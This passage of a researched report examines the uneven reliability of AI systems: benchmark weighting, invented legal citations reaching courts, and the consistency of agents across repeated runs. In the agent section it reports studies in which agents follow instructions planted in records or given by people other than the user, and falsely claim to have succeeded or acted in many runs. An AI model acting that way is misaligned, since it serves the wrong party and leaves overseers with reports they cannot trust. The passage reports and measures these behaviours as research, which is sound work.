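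A retitled version of the paper, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the claim in a more defensible form. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses most are those the system handles worst. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let $\ell_k$ be the average loss on tasks of type $k$, $b_k$ the share of such tasks in the benchmark, and $w_k$ their share in the firm's work. Then

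$$\text{loss in use} - \text{loss on benchmark} = \sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,\ell_k$$

Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of spreadsheet tasks and 20% of tasks that combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Its error rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of both is 11%, but a firm whose work is 80% combined tasks will see errors on 16.4% of its jobs, and a firm with the opposite mix will see errors on 5.6%.

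Gans concludes that AI companies should publish scores by category, so that each firm can weight them by its own mix of tasks. This would help with common errors if the categories were fine enough, but Mollick's two kinds of literary note would probably share a category, and the two kinds of maze might too. Category scores would help less with rare severe errors, because a benchmark with a few hundred items in a category may not reveal any.

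### What training leaves out

Gans models the known points as given. Several other researchers have tried to explain why an AI model learns one task and not its neighbor.

The most common explanation is uneven training data. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI improves fastest where both data and tests are plentiful. Written text records what people concluded, but much less often how they noticed a mistake or why they dropped a bad plan, so models get little practice at either. As an example, they asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practicing chess endgames. The models wrote a working board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions, such as one side being in check on the other's turn. A beginning programmer might have struggled to build the board, but would have tried out the puzzles.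 The program already included software for checking whether a position is legal, but the models didn't use it.

Mineault and colleagues also reviewed the tests that AI companies published with three major models, and found that skills of this kind were badly underrepresented. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the missing tests or data cause the failures. Their classification of abilities is also rather coarse. It lists visual perception among the skills AI has largely mastered, although the best model in ActiveVision failed nine out of ten items.

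Reinforcement learning may be another cause. In this kind of training, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. Morris and colleagues suggest that this training may increase jaggedness by pushing a model toward specific goals. Recent models' results fit this explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and 100% on a cybersecurity test, both areas where programs can check much of the work. Lee's contrast between programming and legal work, mentioned earlier, also fits.

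However, mathematics and programming also have plenty of written material and many paying customers, so it is hard to tell which of these advantages matters most. Checkable answers alone are not enough. Models that excel at mathematics failed nearly all the ActiveVision items, even though a program generates the answer to each one and a developer could produce millions more. Presumably a developer must also decide that a task such as counting loops of rope is worth the training time. Training the same model with and without a particular set of checkable tasks, then testing it on many others, would show much more than comparing finished products.

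*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats both explanations as cases of a more general one. Training applies a limited amount of optimization pressure and distributes it unevenly across a model's abilities. Abilities also interact, so strengthening one can make another easier or harder to strengthen. The paper derives some consequences, including a trade-off between abilities when the total pressure is fixed. It is more a way of organizing the question than a test of it, and it doesn't identify which abilities a firm's supplier has neglected.

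These ideas are difficult to test on a large model because nobody knows exactly what the model needs to compute. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) instead uses very small networks and an artificial game in which the right answer is always known. In each round, the network sees four weights placed in five slots. The total weight in slot 1 determines whether the board is low, middle or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a middle board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the chances of a low, middle or high board in the next round, which depend only on the switch. It therefore needs the total in slot 1 but never the totals in the other four.

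Tsiokos trained the networks only to make the prediction, then checked which totals a simple classifier could recover from their internal states. The classifier recovered the total in slot 1 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals in the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks had largely tracked only the sum their task required, so anyone who saw them handle slot 1 and concluded that they could add would probably have been wrong about slot 2.

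The networks were also uneven at the prediction itself. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). The correct predictions with the switch on and with it off differ by the same amount, so the worst errors were as large as if the networks had used the wrong switch position. They tended to misclassify boards whose totals were close to a cutoff, where a small change in weight changes the category.

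Some of these failures have causes other than a shortage of examples, because a network can have the right information and still use it unreliably. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals and identical training data, changing only how the totals were written. The networks misread between 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own symbol, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Some failures remained even with exact totals, and Tsiokos has no explanation for them. The networks have only a few dozen internal units, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

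If they do, collecting more data will fix some failures but not others. It would also help explain why a model can work well in everyday use for a long time before an unusual combination of circumstances exposes what it never learned. (Why models make up sources is a somewhat different problem, and a later section deals with it.)

### Why people guess wrong

Uneven performance would do less harm if people knew where to expect it. Most people can judge a colleague's abilities fairly well, because someone who can do a hard calculation can nearly always do an easy one, and a single conversation shows a good deal about what a person knows. People seem to apply the same reasoning to AI, where it is much less reliable.

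Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples in which people learned whether one question had been answered correctly and then judged how likely a correct answer to another question was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. People's judgments were regular enough for a language-processing program to predict them. The models' actual successes followed those patterns less well, and when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

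An example with invented numbers shows how a better model can do more harm. A weak model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and people trust it with only 10 of them, of which it gets 9 right. A strong model answers 80 correctly, which impresses people so much that they trust it with 60, of which it gets 51 right. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a mistake loses 10, relying on the weak model loses 1 point overall and relying on the strong one loses 39, because people trusted the strong model with nine questions they should have answered themselves.

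Vafa and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But the mechanism requires only that trust grow faster than accuracy on the tasks that trust leads people to give the system. Trust also changes how the inspection paradox applies in practice, because Gans's walker has to cross the whole bridge, whereas a real user chooses where to step. Choosing well would keep the user off the long spans, but overconfidence could make the experienced risk even worse than 6.8 meters.

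People also misjudge how much time AI saves them and whether they will use it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to save time on every kind of task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), hardly anyone said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after a Monday.

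A poorly chosen synonym is unlikely to bankrupt a firm. But a manager who bases the firm's rules on what employees say they use AI for may have a poor picture of where its errors can enter. The consultants who got the brand case wrong with GPT-4 faced a harder version of this problem, because its answer was well written and most of its work was good.

### Is the unevenness fading?

There is a good case that this unevenness is temporary. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark around a gap between people and machines. A player faces an unfamiliar game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. Every leading AI system scored below 1% at launch, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in its best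 setup.

The model's efficiency is perhaps more impressive than its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even if machines learned to finish the games. Many of the simple errors that people laughed at in 2024 have also disappeared. Both changes suggest that a list of current weaknesses goes out of date quickly, and some of the failures in this section will presumably be fixed within a year.

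The 99.9% score, however, came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%. The model and the type of game were the same, so the 37-point difference came from the surrounding software. A firm that buys access to a model and builds its own tools around it may therefore get very different results from those on the leaderboard. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many jobs lack.

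The trend is hard to judge from test scores because of how researchers choose benchmarks. Once models master a benchmark, researchers build another from tasks that models still fail, as Su and colleagues did, so they will keep publishing failures as long as they can find them. Developers also focus on well-known tests, so gaps may close faster there than elsewhere. Rasheed and colleagues partly avoid these problems by covering a wide range of benchmarks, although they too favored those on which current models had room to improve. In their results, GPT-6 Astra matches or beats people on several tasks where machines used to be weak but is still far behind on some similar tasks.

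For a firm, much depends on how it responds to the improvement. In Gans's model with randomly placed points, $\lambda$ is the number of known points per unit of length, and the average squared error is $1/(3\lambda)$. Let $q$ be the squared error at which using the AI becomes no better than not using it. It is high for work that is easy to check or where little is at stake, and low for work where mistakes are expensive. A firm that can't see where the gaps are gains from using the AI only if

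$$R = 3\lambda q \geq 1$$

Doubling $\lambda$ halves the average error and doubles $R$. But if the firm reacts by giving the system work that can tolerate only half as much error, $R$ returns to its original value, and the firm is no safer relative to what it now has at stake.

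## Why do invented citations keep reaching the courts?

Invented citations keep reaching the courts because AI models can write a convincing reference to a case that doesn't exist, and some people file these references without looking them up. Lawyers have had public warnings since 2023, but court decisions about such filings multiplied until early 2026 and have shown signs of falling only since then.

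The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

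### An appeal with invented witnesses

Three years later, Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, used ChatGPT to prepare an arguably worse brief for the appeal of a client's murder conviction. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, including statements about threats and the shooter's clothing, and misrepresented two decisions of the New Mexico Supreme Court, which was hearing the appeal.

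Aarons admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law before signing, and that he had not told his client. He explained that he "assumed" ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings" and did not compare it with the transcript (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also found that he showed a lack of remorse and of concern for his client (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*).

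A busy court is probably more likely to miss an invented witness than an invented case, because someone has to go through the trial record to discover that a witness never testified, while anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a cited case is missing. Invented testimony also concerns what the client is alleged to have done.

### Two thousand cases, but no error rate

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An entry is normally a decision in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged.

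People representing themselves account for most of the American cases in the database. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide and 1,492 in the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already listed for 2026.

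The lawyers who get caught mostly work in very small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

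Small firms are not necessarily more careless. Most American law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with the share of court filings that small firms write. A large firm may also catch more of its errors before filing, in which case its lawyers could be just as careless individually.

The same missing comparison affects the whole database. The number of recorded cases depends on at least three quantities:

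$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times e \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings written with AI, $e$ is the share of them that reach a court with invented material, and $d$ is the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision Charlotin finds. We know only the product of the three. If $N$ triples, $d$ doubles and $e$ halves, the database grows three times as fast, even though each filing is half as likely to reach a court with invented material. Use of AI has certainly increased. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have presumably become more suspicious too.

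Some of the errors may not come from AI. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write the section containing them, and the court did not decide where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. Fake citations also existed before chatbots, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions one from 2009.

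Counts also depend on which cases they include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 with AI problems in England and Wales. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom, is not limited to one year and includes suspected cases.

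The rate of invented references in scientific papers can be estimated because the total number of references checked is known. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Since the references from 2025 are only part of the 111 million, the rate for that year must be above 0.13%. Nobody has done a similar audit of court filings, many of which are hard to obtain in bulk.

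The problem seems to have peaked, judging by the newest figures. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered."

Some of this fall is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current 2,334 for earlier years. So Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older decisions after 2025 ended, which raised their number by about a third. A revision of that size would erase the fall between the first and third quarters. The drop in the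 fourth quarter looks larger, but he has also had the least time to find those decisions.

### How a model comes to invent a source

An American case citation has a fixed form: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and this form appears so often in its training data that it can reproduce it almost without fail. But each case has its own combination of names, volume and page, which may have appeared in the training data once or never, and the model can produce a correctly formatted citation either way.

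An invented citation may be partly true. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at volume 995, page 348 of a series of federal case reports. That page does contain a case, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reader who knows the series would see nothing odd in the citation.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an explanation that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 for why a model would invent a source instead of leaving a gap. In their account, a model would have to tell valid statements from invalid ones to avoid false statements, and on some facts it can't. The errors persist because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing.

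Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a guess earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Suppose a model gains one point for a correct answer, loses $k$ points for a wrong one, and scores zero for declining to answer. If its probability of being correct is $p$, answering has a positive expected score only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 10 points, the model should answer only when it is at least about 91% sure. A lawyer who faces sanctions would want a high penalty, but an ordinary accuracy test sets it to zero.

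Demir tested how models behave when the right answer is missing. Each test item is a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed. A model must pick the missing description from five options, or choose "none of these." In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. Six generative language models still picked one of the descriptions in 38% to 86% of those items.

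The worst of the six was GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the best was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All six were small or inexpensive models, which Demir ran with little or no reasoning, so the most capable models may well do better. The wide range of results suggests that developers have some control over how often their models invent citations. The results fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation but don't establish it, because Demir did not vary the models' training.

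Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, called Jev, wrongly picked a description in 30% of the items without a right answer, compared with 38% for Gemini. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that did have a right answer, while Gemini did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks but more than 660 additional unnecessary refusals, or about five for each wrong pick avoided. These counts leave out cases where a model picked the wrong description although the right one was there. Someone who scores only accuracy would dislike that trade, but a lawyer might gladly accept it, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and a sanction can harm a career for years.

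### How often the tools get it wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to solve the problem by having the software search a database of real cases and give the results to the model. This helps, but the model still writes the answer and can misdescribe what the search found. Magesh and colleagues tested several such tools, including some marketed as free of hallucinations, and reported in 2025 that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Demir cites an earlier study that found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models.

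Those figures are now out of date, and there does not seem to be a comparable public test of the tools as they stood in 2026. Court orders show that the errors have not disappeared. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction over eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). In April a lawyer before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. By Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers name a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These numbers partly reflect how many lawyers use each tool, so they can't be used to rank the tools by safety.

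In a more recent test of general-purpose chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference did not match. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

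Even a small error rate per citation can leave a large share of briefs with at least one invented case. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a brief of that kind would contain at least one invented case 13% of the time at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. In practice the errors probably cluster in the harder briefs, which would lower these percentages somewhat.

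Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem was not correcting itself. Charlotin is more hopeful, based on later data, and both may be right, since GPT-5.1 is now several releases old. The Princeton measure also excludes citations to real cases that do not support the claim. Demir reports such citations in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) in a public tracker. Better search tools should make citations to nonexistent cases rarer, but a tool that finds a real case can still misread it.

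### From a warning to $110,000

Courts respond to invented citations in widely different ways, most often with a warning. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists for 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 ended in a warning, and only three entries show a sum of money. People representing themselves received warnings in 16 of 28 cases, and lawyers in five of 21. In some of the other decisions, the court ordered an explanation of the error, which may have led to penalties later.

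The larger set of American cases involving lawyers, as Vaquill counted them, shows a similar shape.

| Sum recorded, in dollars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a token 1 dollar | 429 | 73% |
| More than 1 but less than 5,000 | 89 | 15% |
| 5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |

Among the 158 cases with an actual sum to pay, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, about 37 times as much. These sums include fines and payments toward the other side's legal costs. Courts imposed professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 cases, including suspensions in the more serious ones.

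A few large penalties can make up most of the total. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 in American sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, including $109,700 from a single Oregon case and $30,000 from one appeals court fine. Its list is incomplete, with only $5,000 for January, whereas Charlotin records a $7,000 order in Florida that month, and the Pennsylvania sanction adds $4,000. Even with these included, the Oregon case would still account for about 70% of the total.

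That case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, also shows how much a client can lose. The court struck out the briefs. Because the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs had helped produce the fake citations, it also dismissed their claims "with prejudice", so they cannot bring them again. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the lawyers had not tried to verify the citations with a conventional tool. The ABA Journal reported that the plaintiff planned to appeal.

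Clients can also lose a case solely because of their lawyer's conduct. In February 2026 a New York judge ended a case because a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with documents that contained more fake citations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). This outcome is unusual. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* that some lawyers still win despite their fake citations because they were right on the merits.

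The fine is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Aarons paid $5,000, the same as the lawyers in *Mata*, although Aarons's client had been convicted of murder and theirs had a claim against an airline. The penalty column leaves out the value of a lost claim, the time opposing lawyers spend, the harm from a delayed appeal, and the consequences when a judge relies on a fake that nobody notices.

Severity also depends on what the lawyer does next. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It too suggested that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. A firm can therefore limit its loss by admitting the error quickly, though perhaps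 not by much if the client's appeal has already gone wrong.

### Why a short check doesn't happen

Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes, and the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools for doing so. So the cost of a database subscription can't be the whole explanation, at least for lawyers.

Some lawyers believe the software has already checked the citations. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent cases had appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI thought the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Aarons had a vaguer version of the same belief. Others may not realize that they are using AI. A senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian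 report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). In the Oregon case, the fake citations may have come from the client.

People can also learn from experience not to check. At the best rate that Liu and colleagues measured, about 87% of briefs with 11 citations would contain no invented case. A careful lawyer who checked five such briefs would have an even chance of finding no invented cases, and might reasonably wonder whether to check the sixth. Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in general use, where people's trust in a better model can grow faster than its accuracy justifies. If the error rate falls, the number of invented citations that reach a court might therefore fall by less.

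Checking citations also takes time, and lawyers have given judges lack of time as an excuse. The checking now takes longer because newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which are harder to verify. Lawyers who work alone have no junior colleague to do it for them. It is even harder for people representing themselves, since many have no access to commercial databases and don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

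The quick check also misses real cases that do not support the argument, because someone has to read the decision to find that out. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, although all the cases were real. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyers in Oregon had similarly deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims in place, which the judge called a coverup.

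Courts and regulators have responded mainly with rules. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch for its citations. Such rules may help people who would otherwise forget to check, but they will do less for a lawyer who sincerely thinks the tool has verified everything. The lawyer who removed the quotation marks chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that already had rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm.

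## Do AI agents repeat their successes?

AI agents often fail at tasks they have completed before, even when the task hasn't changed. This matters most to a firm that lets an agent act on its own, because the firm is relying on the agent to keep doing what it did when the firm tested it. A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation before filing, but a firm whose agent issues refunds may find a mistake only after the money has been paid.

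The most detailed study of the problem comes from Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues, whose four requirements for reliable agents appeared earlier, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little.

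### Five runs of every task

The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

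The researchers measured consistency by having each model attempt every task five times under the same conditions. To test robustness, they reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. They tested predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it was. To assess bounded severity, they had a language model check the records of the runs for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

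Newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, and they clearly broke fewer rules. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

However, the models improved less at telling their successes from their failures, an ability that good calibration does not guarantee. The researchers measured this ability, called discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Suppose an agent fails on 10 jobs in 100 and a person has time to review the 10 with the lowest confidence. The reviewer would see all 10 failures if discrimination were perfect, but only one on average if confidence were unrelated to success.

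Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. A person would probably find the rewording much easier to handle than the broken tool. The newest models were only modestly better at this.

Consistency was low across all the models, and the leading ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to solve a problem.

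### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

The consistency score introduced earlier is the average over all tasks of $(2r - 1)^2$, where $r$ is the share of runs that succeed. (An early preprint of the study stated this calculation incorrectly.)

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One is erratic and succeeds on 90% of its runs of every task. The other is steady and always succeeds on nine tasks in ten but always fails on the rest.

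| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |
| Tasks right in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Tasks right in at least one of five runs | 99.999% | 90% |

The steady agent is much easier to manage if the same jobs keep coming back, because a firm can learn which ones it fails. If the firm tried the erratic agent once on each of 100 recurring jobs and had people take over the 10 or so it failed, the agent would still fail one time in ten on the rest.

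This advantage shrinks if every job is new, because the firm can't recognize the jobs that will fail. The erratic agent almost always gets a task right at least once in five runs, which helps a firm that can easily pick out the right answer. For some work, such as brainstorming, a firm would not want the same output every time.

A firm may also be able to fix a consistent failure instead of working around it. Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Grouping the Stochastic Machine*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 six programming tasks, five times each. The model passed five of the tasks every time and failed the sixth every time for the same reason. Its program was supposed to report when a number was too large, but it first tried to store the number in a variable too small to hold it, and so reported that the input was not a number. After Andrikopoulos added one written rule about using a larger variable, the model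 passed the sixth task in all five runs.

A later model failed the same task in four of five runs, all for the same reason, and passed every run when it had the rules. A firm has to read the failures as well as count them, because the count alone makes the model look erratic. Andrikopoulos also wrote five new tasks to provoke mistakes that the existing rules covered, and the model passed them all without the rules. This suggests that firms will find weak points more easily by testing ordinary work than by guessing where they are, though the evidence is one task and a handful of runs.

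Consistency scores are hard to compare between models of different ability because the lowest possible score depends on accuracy. For an agent with overall accuracy $A$, that minimum is $(2A-1)^2$, which is 0.64 at an accuracy of either 90% or 10%, but zero at 50%. Models with middling accuracy can therefore be the most inconsistent, while a weak model can score well by failing hard tasks every time. This may partly explain why the small models scored well. Using only five runs also tends to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. The agent in the table would score about 0.71 on average, instead of 0.64.

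### Lost ability and lost repeatability

An agent that did well in a trial may do worse in a firm's real systems, either because it can no longer do certain tasks there or because it can still do them but less consistently.

Suppose an AI agent's success rate falls from 90% to 45%. If it now has a 45% chance of succeeding on each task, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed on 91% of tasks. If instead it always fails on 55% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, four attempts are no better than one.

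In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran a test that helps separate these. They took 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, including a payment app, and planted up to four everyday hazards in each. The hazards were a request from someone other than the user to change the task, an instruction in a record to do something unrelated, a suggestion to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve, and an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action, such as a payment, went through.

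With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56%. Of the hazards, requests from other people reduced the stronger models' success the most. With these requests present, those models failed on average 55% of the tasks they had passed without them.

Most of this looks like lost ability rather than inconsistency. Lia and Dipta gave 13 of the models four attempts, and for 12 of them the best of four attempts with the hazards was still worse than a single attempt without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on its best of four attempts with the hazards and 93% on a single attempt without them. If the hazards had only made the model erratic, four attempts would have recovered much more. "Ability" here includes not obeying the wrong person, which many agents did despite explicit system-level instructions. The strongest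 models also became less consistent.

The agents' own reports also became less trustworthy. The share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed to have succeeded or taken an action rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. A firm that monitored its agents by reading their summaries might not notice that anything had changed.

These results seem to conflict with the Princeton finding that agents cope well with broken tools. The difference may depend on which tool fails. An agent can safely repeat a search that timed out, but if it repeats a payment without checking whether the first one went through, it may pay twice. Of the four hazards, this one caused the weaker models to fail most often, on 34% of the tasks they had previously passed.

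### How success falls with length

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete with a metric called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long skilled people take to do each task. Most of the tasks involve software. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

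A 50% horizon could describe either an erratic agent or a steady one, as noted earlier. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, was closer to the steady one on tasks near that length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. That implies a consistency score of at least 0.67 on those tasks, whereas an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score zero.

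The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these curves, which Mineault and colleagues describe. If a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $s$, it completes the whole task with probability $s^n$. An agent that is right on 99% of steps would complete 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. In terms of time, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ would complete a task of length $t$ with probability

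$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

The 80% horizon would then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Mineault and colleagues found that the ratio in METR's data has instead stayed at about 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but their success rate falls with task length in much the same way.

A ratio below 0.32 means the failure rate drops as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues think the later stages of training may have taught models some of the skills people use to recover from mistakes. But the same pattern would appear if some kinds of long task were easy for an agent and others impossible. The agent would keep succeeding at the easy kinds, even very long ones, without ever recovering from a mistake. GPT-5's results suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

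The lower ratio is worse for a cautious firm because, given the same 50% horizon, the agent is highly reliable only on shorter tasks, although it succeeds more often on very long ones.

### What a firm that needs 99% can expect

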